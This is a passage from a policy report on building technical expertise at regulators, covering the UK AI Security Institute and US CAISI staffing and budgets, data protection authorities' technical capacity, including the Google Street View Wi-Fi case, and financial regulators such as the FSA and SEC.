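Several of AISI's leaders have already left their posts. By November 2026 its careers page described Irving as former Chief Scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as former Research Director. Leung gave up the full-time technology post for personal reasons and became Vice-Chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The director has changed twice in about a year. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott on an interim basis in 2025 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August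 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped to set up AISI. Turnover among the people who run tests matters more for AISI's technical capacity, but these changes don't show how many of them have left.

### AISI's headcount and budget

The New York Times's May 2026 figure of "roughly 100 employees" at the AI Security Institute (AISI) almost certainly counts only technical staff. AISI told Transformer that it had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and its description of itself now lists "100+ technical staff" separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister also referred to more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026). The Cooperative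 AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about the departure of an AISI strategist, describes the institute as having grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

More than half of AISI's staff are not technical specialists. Some negotiate with companies, handle security, recruit people and explain results to ministers, which researchers would otherwise have to do. If a regulator budgets only for evaluators, they will probably spend much of their time on such work.

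AISI advertises a budget of £66 million per financial year, but the science ministry's published spending plan (DSIT, 2025) gives that amount only for 2025/26. The plan allocates £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations". Inflation would reduce what this buys each year. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million without stating which years it covers (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it covers the same four years, AISI's budget will rise to an average of £90 million a year.

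In May, The New York Times gave another figure, £360 million. The official plan totals £306 million for the five years from 2025/26, so the newspaper's figure probably includes earlier funding. It can't include the extra £120 million, because the government had not yet announced it.

Salaries account for a fairly small part of this money. Even if AISI paid 100 technical staff the full £145,000 each, and added its 28.97% pension contribution on the whole amount, the bill would be about £18.7 million, less than a third of £60 million. AISI also needs money for computing, research grants and its other staff, but it could probably afford to pay its best evaluators more. Government pay rules therefore probably limit their salaries more than its budget does.

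### CAISSI's funding and the layoff threat

CAISI has much less money. Congress gave it $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funds at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund.

Comparisons with AISI vary because these totals differ. Transformer wrote in July that AISI's budget was almost six times CAISI's, which fits budgets of £66 million and $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which fits $10 million and £60 million.

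If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and equipment, $10 million would pay for only 40 people at the centre and leave nothing for computing or contractors. The centre has nevertheless recruited some prominent researchers, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs, so outside specialists can contribute without joining the civil service.

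A bill the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Kratsios also supported more resources and spoke of bringing in talented people for tours of duty, as AISI does.

Job insecurity, as well as pay, might make a skilled person hesitate to join. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were expecting dismissal. The threat extended to the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff and called the institute "effectively done for", but it survived.

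The threat was especially serious because the institute was new. Axios reported that most of its staff were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. The same order would have cut only the latest recruits at an older agency, but the institute could have lost most of its team at once. Even without dismissals, such a threat encourages the people with the best outside offers to leave first. The centre's leadership has since been unstable too. One director lasted four days in April 2026, and the next resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described plans to transfer three senior officials.

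### Why retention matters

An office's long-term size depends on departures as much as on hiring. Suppose an office with N staff hires h people and loses a fraction r of its staff each year. Headcount stops changing when departures, rN, equal hires, h, so the office's long-term size is N = h/r.

These figures are illustrative, because public reports of departures don't include an exit rate for any of the three bodies. The last column is based on the think tanks' request that the office grow from 36 people to 160, with the assumptions that it has four years to do so and that new recruits stay at least until the end of their first year.

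| Share of staff leaving each year | Average stay | Steady headcount with 20 hires a year | Yearly hires needed to grow from 36 to 160 in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 200 | About 40 |
| 20% | 5 years | 100 | About 49 |
| One-third | 3 years | 60 | About 64 |
| 50% | 2 years | 40 | About 84 |

An office that hires 20 people a year and keeps them for five years on average will eventually have a steady staff of 100, while one that keeps them for two years will have 40. Both will have 20 people who joined in the past year, so the first office will have 80 more experienced staff and the second only 20. Elicitation depends heavily on practice with earlier models, so the second office may struggle to train its recruits while also running tests.

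Short stays can work if an office has plenty of good applicants and a permanent core of staff to train them. AISI may have both. Its careers page listed no open technical roles in November 2026, which could mean its teams were full or it was waiting for the new money. It has also put some of its knowledge into written protocols and software, such as its open-source testing tool Inspect, which remain when their authors leave.

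Staff departures cause more problems for an enforcement body. A company may challenge an AI Office decision long after the evaluation, when the people who ran the test have left, possibly for that company or a competitor. Complete records would let their successors repeat the test, but would be less helpful for explaining the original evaluators' judgements, such as why they stopped adjusting the prompts.

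### Whether to recruit from AI companies

Petropoulos and Reddel favour hiring from leading AI companies. They point out that the UK and US institutes treated hiring people with this experience as a measure of their own success, and that the UK institute recruited staff with more than 50 years of it between them within three months. People who have recently built leading models know which testing methods work and where a company's evaluation is likely to be weak. This knowledge is hard to get in other ways. The New York Times reported that even AISI doesn't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Former employees can recognise when a company's answer is implausible, even though they can't disclose their former employers' secrets.

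Knowledge gained inside an AI company goes out of date quickly, which is an argument for short appointments. An evaluator who has spent ten years at a regulator understands its procedures and past cases, but last worked inside an AI company several generations of models ago. A regulator probably needs some long-serving staff and some recent arrivals.

The main objection to hiring people from AI companies is that they may have conflicts of interest. They may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to return. Owning shares can bias an evaluator in favour of that company and against its rivals. Staff on short tours of duty also have a reason to avoid antagonising the companies they examine, which are their most likely future employers.

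Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining what became AISI, a choice he called "expensive". The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026, according to the New York Times. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would have grown to $22.5 million if new investors had not diluted it. Dilution would make the actual gain smaller, but still far more than a public salary could replace.

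A strict rule requiring staff to sell shares protects a regulator's independence but will deter some of the people it most wants to hire. Disclosure and recusal, which means keeping someone away from cases involving a particular company, are less of a burden on recruits. US criminal law already bars federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own financial interests, so they generally have to sell their shares or stay out of those matters. The EU's Staff Regulations similarly require officials to avoid matters in which they have a personal interest.

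Recusal is difficult for a small team. If the AI Office had three biological weapons specialists and two had worked for OpenAI, only one could test an OpenAI model. Anyone who owned shares in a competitor would also have to recuse themselves. With 40 people covering several dangers, the Office might have to choose between an evaluator with a conflict and one without the right expertise.

Selling shares also doesn't prevent conflicts of interest over future jobs. Under the Staff Regulations, staff who leave the EU institutions must report any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the move or set conditions if the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests. Using this power strictly would make the AI Office less attractive to researchers who plan to return to industry. Most of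 the evidence on whether such moves weaken enforcement comes from financial regulators, which have for decades exchanged staff with the firms they supervise.

Governments may also distrust a recruit's loyalties for political reasons. Transformer attributed the removal of Collin Burns, who served as CAISI director for four days, partly to the Trump administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

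AISI can manage many of these conflicts through disclosure and the sale of shares, because it has no power to punish anyone. The AI Office needs stronger safeguards, since a company facing a fine would very likely object if a former employee of its main rival had run the decisive test. The Office could still use that person's skills without relying on their impartiality. For example, former company researchers could build the exercises and train colleagues before the Office chooses a model to investigate. Staff with no ties to the model's developer or its competitors could then run the test and write the finding.

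## How data protection authorities acquired technical expertise

The EU's data protection authorities gained large powers over technology companies when few of their staff could examine the technology. Under the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, they could fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. They could also demand information, enter a company's premises and inspect its computers. Some already had similar inspection powers, but the size of the fines changed how companies treated the authorities. One official interviewed for *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, recalled that the authority used to talk to companies' junior IT staff and now met directors and their lawyers.

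Lawyers and caseworkers made up much of the staff at data protection authorities. The authorities could therefore respond to companies' lawyers, but they had far fewer people who could work out what a company's software did with personal data.

### Counting the specialists

The company Brave asked the DPAs how many employees with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement, excluding those who only maintained the office's computers. Brave's *Europe’s governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) covers the national authorities of the 27 EU countries and the UK, and Germany's regional authorities. Only six of the 28 countries had more than ten such specialists.

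| Country | Technical specialists, 2020 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 101 | Spread over federal and regional authorities |
| Spain | 36 | |
| France | 28 | |
| UK | 22 | 3% of 680 staff; includes one vacancy |
| Ireland | 21 | 15% of staff; led 127 cross-border cases |
| Greece | 12 | Includes five recruits whose start the pandemic had delayed |

Only five countries' data protection authorities had more than ten technical specialists, not counting five Greek recruits who had not yet started. Half of the authorities had five or fewer, and seven had two or fewer. A few, such as Austria's, relied on outside consultants.

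Brave had an interest in the result, since it makes a web browser that blocks online trackers, and its report includes a page advertising the browser. Brave's *New data on GDPR enforcement agencies reveal why the GDPR is failing* also announced a complaint to the European Commission about 27 governments, made the day the report was published. But Brave defined specialists generously, counting vacancies and people in policy, research and certification, so the UK's 22 posts included a data ethics adviser and a postdoctoral fellow. A stricter count would have been even lower. Brave's interest is a better reason to doubt its explanation of weak enforcement than to doubt its figures.

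A large budget doesn't guarantee a large technical team. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cost about three times as much to run as its French and Spanish counterparts but had fewer technical specialists than either.

Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner, who produced Brave's report, repeated the count a year later for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). ICCL's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) counted 293 specialists in the EU, or 9.7% of 3,014 staff. This total excluded the UK, where the ICO had 13 people in its cyber investigations team. The 2020 total was 305, or 283 without the UK. The real increase was probably somewhat larger than ten, because the 2021 count left out vacancies and a Bavarian authority that had not supplied data.

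Later official figures don't separate technical staff from others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, asks them whether they have enough staff. According to FRA, 24 authorities said they were understaffed in 2022, and 23 said so in 2023. Authorities that want larger budgets have a reason to say they are understaffed, but outside reviewers have sometimes agreed. In Lithuania, a justice ministry audit in 2021 found that the DPA would need twice as many staff to carry out its duties.

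### Missing people, time and tools

FRA's study gives a better idea of what the shortage meant in practice. Its researchers conducted 70 interviews at the authorities of all 27 EU countries between June 2022 and June 2023, usually with the head of the authority and the officials responsible for cooperation and for investigations. The interviews were confidential, and FRA did not check what people told it. The interviews are good evidence of the problems officials noticed, but weaker evidence of how much those problems affected enforcement.

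Interviewees in almost ten countries said they had too few information technology experts, and one authority had only two. At least eight authorities trained specialists who then left for better-paid private jobs, and several had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. The GDPR also increased outside demand for staff by requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. One privacy association estimated that 500,000 organisations had done so by 2019, and some interviewees blamed this demand for a "brain drain".

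The experts who stayed had little time for research. The GDPR obliges an authority to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones, so staff who might have studied new technologies instead handled disputes between neighbours or customers' requests for their data. Most interviewees said their authority had almost no practical experience of cases involving new technologies such as AI.

Some authorities also lacked basic equipment. Interviewees said they could not afford portable forensic devices, which investigators use to copy and examine data at a company's premises. Others wanted legal powers to search a website or buy something under a false or concealed identity, which would let investigators see what an ordinary customer sees without alerting the company. Two interviewees had trouble even finding out who was responsible for an app or online platform.

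At two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient.

### Google's Wi-Fi data

The British and French investigations of Google's Street View cars show how technical skill may change what a regulator finds. The cars photographed streets for Google's online maps and recorded signals from the Wi-Fi networks they passed. In May 2010, Google admitted that the cars had also collected fragments of payload data, the content people were sending over unprotected networks.

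Google argued that the fragments were unlikely to contain much information, since the cars' equipment changed channels five times a second. But CIO's *Google fined 100K euros for Street View collection of Wi-Fi data* points out that Wi-Fi networks typically ran at up to 54 million bits per second. At that speed, a network could send 10.8 million bits, or about 1.35 megabytes, in a fifth of a second, which is more than 10,000 times the size of a username and password.

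The French authority, the CNIL, inspected Google on 19 May, five days after the company's admission. By 17 June it had reported that the Wi-Fi data included email passwords and the content of emails, according to Hunton's *French Data Protection Authority Investigates Google Street View*. The CNIL already had a unit of specialised engineers who analysed technologies from biometrics to electronic voting, according to its *31e rapport d’activité 2010* (2011). These engineers presumably examined the Wi-Fi data.

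The CNIL's 32-page ruling gave examples of people's logins to sex-related websites, with the time and exact location, and of details of a patient's care. On one hard disk from the area around the town of Millau, the CNIL found more than 185,000 device addresses but only about 6,000 network names. Nobody outside Google seems to have known that the cars had recorded the addresses of connected computers, printers and phones as well as those of Wi-Fi access points. The CNIL had also asked for parts of the program that collected the data, but Google did not supply them, according to the CNIL notice reproduced in Lexing's *Google "Street View"* (2011). In March 2011, the CNIL fined Google €100,000, its largest penalty up to then (Bhatti, 2011, *In Largest Fine, CNIL Duns Google €100,000 For WiFi Collection*).

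The ICO, by contrast, sent two senior officials with long experience of data protection law to Google's premises in July 2010. They chose a sample of the payload data and looked at it during a visit of about two and a half hours. These details come from a minister's written answer to Parliament, quoted in Silicon UK's *ICO Named ‘Keystone Kops’ Over WiSpy Investigation*. On 29 July, six weeks after the CNIL's first findings, the ICO said what it had seen did not include "meaningful personal details that could be linked to an identifiable person", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Data Protection E-news* (2010).

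| | UK | France |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Two senior officials with expertise in data protection law | Probably the CNIL's own engineers |
| Material | A sample that the officials chose | Payload data and disks from the cars |
| First finding | July 2010: no meaningful personal details | June 2010: email passwords and content |
| Later finding | November 2010: a significant breach of the law | March 2011: passwords, websites visited and users' locations |
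| Outcome | A formal undertaking from Google, and later an order to delete data | €100,000 fine |

In October 2010, Google admitted that its Street View cars had captured some entire emails, web addresses and passwords. The ICO then found a significant breach, according to Hunton's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office Finds Google Street View Violated Data Protection Act*. Christopher Graham, the Information Commissioner, still defended the choice of staff. He said that most of the ICO's work "isn't about technology" and required legal expertise "rather than a geek", according to Silicon UK's *Information Commissioner Rejects MP’s Criticism*.

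A small sample was a poor basis for reassurance. If one fragment in 1,000 contained a password, someone who read 100 fragments chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%). An engineer would probably have asked for all the data and written a program to search it for passwords and email addresses, which takes little longer for a million fragments than for a hundred.

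The ICO may also have depended on Google to make the data readable. In 2012 it questioned whether Google had "pre-prepared" the material for the visit. Google replied that it had only converted the raw data, Out-Law News reported. Google may well have been right, but two lawyers without technical help would have struggled to check the conversion.

The two investigations differed in more than skill. The ICO conceded in July that authorities abroad might find more when they analysed all their data, according to IT Pro's *Google given all clear over Wi-Fi affair*. In November it called its own visit a preliminary assessment and said it had been waiting for their results, according to a statement the blogger Dissent (2010) reproduced in *The ICO's latest position on Google Street View*. The ICO could have hired an outside analyst if it had wanted a fuller answer sooner. The legal position also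 differed. IT Pro's *ICO to revisit Google Street View case* reported that the ICO could not fine Google because the breach predated its power to do so, although Hunton describes the undertaking as something the ICO chose over a fine. An engineer would very likely have changed the ICO's conclusion in July 2010, but perhaps not the penalty.

Even a full analysis of the disks could not show why Google had collected the data. Google told the ICO in 2010 that the collection was a mistake. In April 2012, the US communications regulator published a report describing how an engineer had designed the software to collect payload data that might be useful for other Google services. After reading it, the ICO reopened its investigation and concluded that Google had probably collected the data deliberately, according to IAPP's *UK ICO writes to Google Street View* (2012). A regulator investigating an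 AI company may have the same problem. Its engineers can establish what a model does, but someone has to obtain internal documents and question employees to learn what the company knew or intended.

Inside Privacy's *Google Contacts ICO Stating That It Still Holds Some Street View Payload* reported in 2012 that Google had also kept some of the British data it was supposed to have deleted. The ICO later ordered the company to delete it within 35 days, according to TechRadar's *Information Commissioner hits Google over Street View*. The ICO had already said in November 2010 that it was recruiting a technology adviser and planned a panel of industry experts. Ten years after that statement, it had the 22 technical posts that Brave counted.

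### Laboratories and AI units

The CNIL added to its technical staff gradually. In January 2011, it created a directorate for foresight and innovation, where engineers and lawyers could study new technologies with sociologists and economists. It also built a laboratory to run its own experiments. In one early project, the CNIL and Inria, a French public research institute, installed monitoring software on smartphones to record which personal data apps used. Staff could learn how apps behaved without waiting for a complaint, and could reuse the software in later work.

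In January 2023, the CNIL set up an AI department of five people, including lawyers and engineers. The team was small for a technology used in almost every sector, but it could draw on engineers elsewhere in the organisation. An authority with only two technical specialists could not have set up a similar department without abandoning other work.

Poland's DPA also has a department for new technologies. According to FRA, it writes opinions for other departments on how IT systems handle personal data, and gets help from the authority's own IT staff. This arrangement lets a small group of specialists support many investigations. But caseworkers have to recognise a technical problem before they can ask for help, and the two ICO officials who visited Google in 2010 might not have known to ask.

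The Dutch authority took on a wider but less technical job. Since 2023, it has coordinated the Dutch agencies that supervise algorithms. Its duties include identifying risks that affect several sectors, promoting a common interpretation of the rules and setting up a public register of algorithms. This coordination should prevent agencies from duplicating each other's work or giving companies contradictory advice. But none of these duties requires the authority to test an AI model, so the size of such a directorate is a poor measure of a country's technical evaluation capacity.

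Smaller authorities can also turn to the EDPB's pool of outside experts.

### Testing an AI model for personal data

DPAs need technical evidence to determine whether an AI model itself contains personal data. The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. A company may train a model on web pages that mention millions of people, but it then distributes a set of weights, in which nobody can look up a name. One official told FRA's interviewers that it was hard to judge whether the GDPR covered an algorithm that had used personal data only in training.

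The European Data Protection Board decided in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training material, or obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

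If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR continues to apply to the model itself, and its developer may have to deal with people's requests to correct or erase their data. The developer therefore has a strong reason to argue that the risk of personal data being extracted from the model is insignificant, and the authority has to be able to judge the evidence.

Researchers can test a model for personal data in several ways. They can prompt it with the beginning of a training document and see whether it continues the text word for word. In a membership inference attack, they try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts that record unusually well. They can also try to reconstruct training data from the model's weights or outputs. Under the Opinion, authorities should look at how well a model resists such attacks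 and at the developer's documentation of its tests.

A small number of failed attempts to extract personal data proves little, as with tests of hacking ability. If testers send a model 10,000 independent queries and none produces personal data, they can be 95% confident, by the approximation 3/n, that the rate for such queries is below 0.03%. If users send a million similar queries a day, the model could still reveal personal data up to 300 times a day. The Opinion sets no numerical limit, so the authority has to decide whether that rate is insignificant and defend its decision if the developer appeals.

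Testers also have to distinguish facts a model has memorized from facts it has inferred. A model that gives the right home town for someone with a regional surname may have inferred it from the name. Testers can check by asking the same questions about people who were not in the training data and seeing whether the model does equally well, but usually only the developer knows who was in that data.

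In June 2025, the CNIL launched a project called PANAME with France's cybersecurity agency and other public research partners. They planned to spend 18 months developing a software library for testing whether models reveal personal data. A shared library could save each authority from writing its own tests, and make it harder for a company to dismiss an unfavourable result by claiming the method was improvised.

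### How far the shortage explains weak enforcement

Brave blamed the GDPR's weak enforcement on governments that had not given their DPAs enough technical staff or money for court cases. The Street View case supports part of this argument, since the ICO missed something that a more technical examination would probably have found. But the countries with the most specialists did not always enforce the law most actively, and several other causes could explain the delays in enforcement.

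The lead-authority system is probably the most important of these factors in cases against the largest companies. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment normally leads the investigation. Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish authority led the cases against them. By May 2021, it was the lead authority in 164 cross-border cases and had sent draft decisions to the other authorities in only four, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

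Ireland had the fifth-largest technical team among the 28 countries in Brave's count, but it was poorly equipped for its caseload. It had about 7% of the specialists and received 21% of the complaints that authorities referred to one another. If its 21 specialists had divided the 164 cases equally, each would have had about eight. Germany's 101 specialists could not normally take over a case from Ireland. The lead-authority system therefore made the shortage worse by sending the hardest cases to a country with a modest share of the experts.

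A comparison with Spain suggests that staffing was not the main reason for Ireland's delays. Spain's authority had 36 technical specialists in 2020, 1.7 times as many as Ireland's, but its 2021 budget was smaller, at €15.8 million compared with about €19 million. It produced 41 draft decisions in the three years to May 2021, about ten times as many as Ireland. Spain's cases may have been simpler, since most of the largest technology companies were in Ireland, but the gap in output is much wider than the gap in technical staff. Ryan and Toner also changed their emphasis between their two reports. In 2021 they called Ireland the GDPR's worst bottleneck and treated the lack of specialists as a further problem.

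Procedure also slowed the authorities. National laws differ, for example, on whether an investigator can widen a case after finding something unexpected, which complicates joint work. According to FRA, Denmark's authority mapped its internal processes and removed unnecessary steps, and its case-handling times fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. Hiring engineers would not have produced that improvement, but handling routine complaints faster can free engineers for investigations.

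Companies increasingly challenge DPAs' decisions in court, and interviewees told FRA that defending them was expensive. Half of the national authorities Brave counted had annual budgets of €5 million or less, so one long case against a large company could use up a large share of a year's budget. Brave argued that authorities hesitated to act for this reason even when wrongdoing was clear. If so, more technologists alone would have made little difference, though good technical evidence may make a decision easier to defend. The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever* accepted that the shortage of specialists slowed investigations, but argued that authorities also needed experienced lawyers to take on well-funded opponents.

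Political will is harder to measure, partly because it affects all the other causes. In July 2021, an Irish parliamentary committee urged the DPA to shift its emphasis from guidance to enforcement, which suggests that its choices mattered as well as its resources. Governments also set their DPAs' budgets. Portugal cut its authority's budget by €203,000 between 2018 and 2020, and budget officials in four countries refused increases on the grounds that the authority's functions had not changed. A government that doesn't want strict enforcement can leave its DPA short of both engineers and lawyers. The countries with the fewest specialists might therefore have the weakest enforcement even if the shortage of specialists was not the main cause.

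The shortage of technologists therefore seems to have mattered most where an authority had to discover a breach itself, and less where cases stalled for legal or political reasons. The AI Office starts from a stronger position than most DPAs did, because its safety unit probably has about as many technical staff as the best-staffed national authorities outside Germany had in 2020. Ireland's record shows that a team of this size can still produce very few decisions.

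## How financial conduct regulators acquired technical expertise

In the late 2000s, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) each had well over 2,000 employees, far more than any data protection authority, but each still missed serious trouble at a firm it was supervising. Money was not their main shortage, and both added specialists after these failures. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) hired technologists from the time it opened in 2011, but its new leaders dismissed most of them in 2025.

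### Levy funding and Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, insurers and markets until 2013, charged the firms it regulated an annual levy. Each year it estimated its costs, consulted firms on the fees and divided the total among them according to their size and type of business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over supervising firms' conduct in 2013, is funded the same way. A levy lets a regulator grow without waiting for parliament to approve more money, though the firms that pay it usually resist large increases.

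The FSA had secure funding but still assigned too few people to the bank Northern Rock. Scoop's *Cablegate*, which reproduces a leaked US embassy cable, describes how Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other banks rather than using customers' deposits. Mortgages last for decades, so it had to keep renewing the short-term loans. When other banks stopped lending in August 2007, Northern Rock turned to the Bank of England for help. Its depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised it in February 2008.

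Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, ordered an internal audit of how the agency had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) lists the main findings. The supervisory team did not press the bank's management about the danger that changing markets posed to its business model. Line managers did not check the team's work properly, and too few people were supervising the bank directly. Three heads of department had been responsible for the bank in turn, and supervisors had held only eight regular meetings with it in more than two and a half years.

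In early 2006, an FSA panel placed Northern Rock under the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The next review was due in early 2009, a year after the bank's nationalisation. Even a two-year gap would have put it in early 2008, also too late, so only frequent contact between reviews could have alerted the FSA in time.

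Poor records made the Northern Rock failure harder to explain. Staff did not record some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, noted that even the FSA's own auditors could not fully establish what had happened.

Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. Sants called its effect on the outcome "impossible to judge", according to Langton (2008) in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*. A supervisor who saw the danger would still have had to persuade a profitable bank to change how it borrowed. Other authorities were also unprepared. In 2004, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. They did some work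 on the problem but did not make it a priority.

After the audit, the FSA set up a group of specialists for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Sants promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2008, according to MPA's *FSA failed Northern Rock*. Walsh (2008) reported that the FSA expected to add 100 staff by March 2009, for a total of more than 600. That total presumably covers only certain supervisors, since the FSA employed far more people. Assuming each recruit cost £100,000 a year, the 100 would have added £10 million a year to the levy, compared with the tens of billions the state had by then lent Northern Rock.

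### Madoff's missing trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, told clients he was trading shares and options for them. In December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), a report by the SEC's inspector general, examined why the agency had not caught him.

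The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The inspector general concluded that the agency had "more than ample information" to justify a thorough inquiry. According to beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the inspector general found no evidence that any of the staff involved had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that influenced their work. Incompetence therefore explains the failure better than corruption does.

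Assessing some of the evidence against Madoff required an understanding of options. Harry Markopolos, an options expert who had worked for a competitor, told the SEC that Madoff's strategy could not produce the returns he reported, and that there were not enough options on the market to carry it out. One SEC examination team consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of trading shares or options.

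Checking whether Madoff's trades existed would have taken much less expertise. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of holdings in US shares, and could have told the SEC whether Madoff held the shares he claimed. SEC staff relied mainly on Madoff's own answers and documents. During one examination they drafted a request to another regulator for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. An examiner used to working with large data files would probably have sent it.

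An AI regulator could make the same mistake by checking a company's evaluation only against logs the company supplied. Its staff need to know what independent evidence is available, such as the results they would get by rerunning a sample of the tests.

### Reconstructing the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the US futures regulator published their full explanation of this "flash crash" on 30 September, 147 days later. The explanation centred on one investment company's automated sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth $4.1 billion.

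The investigation took so long partly because the SEC lacked suitable data. Its usual source was the consolidated tape, a combined record of trades and the best prices on each exchange. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) explains that the tape left out trades of fewer than 100 shares for nearly all stocks. It also left out orders to buy below or sell above the best available prices. *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* (Flanagan, 2014) points out that nobody could use the tape to reconstruct exactly what happened at a given moment. Staff had to obtain more detailed records from exchanges and trading firms and combine them.

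The table shows an invented example of the offers to buy one company's shares before and after traders cancel most of their orders. With fewer offers left, a large sale pushes the price down further.

| Price offered | Shares wanted before cancellations | Shares wanted after cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 500 | 500 |
| $19.99 | 4,000 | 0 |
| $19.98 | 6,000 | 0 |
| $19.50 | 5,000 | 500 |
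| $15.00 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Before the cancellations, selling 5,000 shares at once pushes the price down two cents, to $19.98. After them, the same sale uses up the offers to buy at $20.00 and $19.50 and pushes the price down to $15.00, a fall of 25%. The tape looks the same just before either sale because it records only the best offer to buy, 500 shares at $20.00. An investigator with only the tape would see the price collapse but not the cancellations that made it possible.

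The SEC began using its Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) in early 2013. MIDAS collects exchanges' detailed data feeds, so staff can see all the displayed orders and when traders added, changed or cancelled them. Gregg Berman, an SEC official, called this "full depth of book analysis", according to FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system*. National Law Review's *SEC Launches Public Website Analyzing Exchange Data* put the volume at a billion records a day.

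MIDAS also let staff study ordinary trading days. Before 2013, the SEC needed months of work to collect this kind of detail for a single extraordinary event. With MIDAS, it could measure how often traders normally cancelled orders and judge whether a sudden rise in cancellations was unusual.

Data like those in MIDAS can reveal large orders appearing and vanishing, but investigators need other records to find out who placed them. In 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating futures prices, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. The authorities' 2010 explanation of the crash had not mentioned him, and experts still disagree about how much he contributed to it.

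The SEC got MIDAS running fairly quickly because it bought existing technology. It learned to monitor high-frequency traders with a system based on software from one of them, Tradeworx. The agency then depended on its supplier. In 2017 it announced in *Intent to Sole Source MIDAS* that it intended to buy MIDAS services from a single source. The supplier changed two years later only because another company, MayStreet, acquired the business, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Contracts MayStreet to Provide Market Data for MIDAS*.

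The UK's FCA later used trading data that MIDAS and similar systems lack. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), two of whom worked at the FCA, obtained the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. When several firms race to trade at an outdated price, an order book shows only the winner, but the failed messages also show the losers.

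These races happened about once a minute for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, and usually lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume. The FCA could ask for this material because it had legal powers over the exchange, but its economists also had to know that the failed messages existed and why they were useful.

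### The rise and decline of the CFPB

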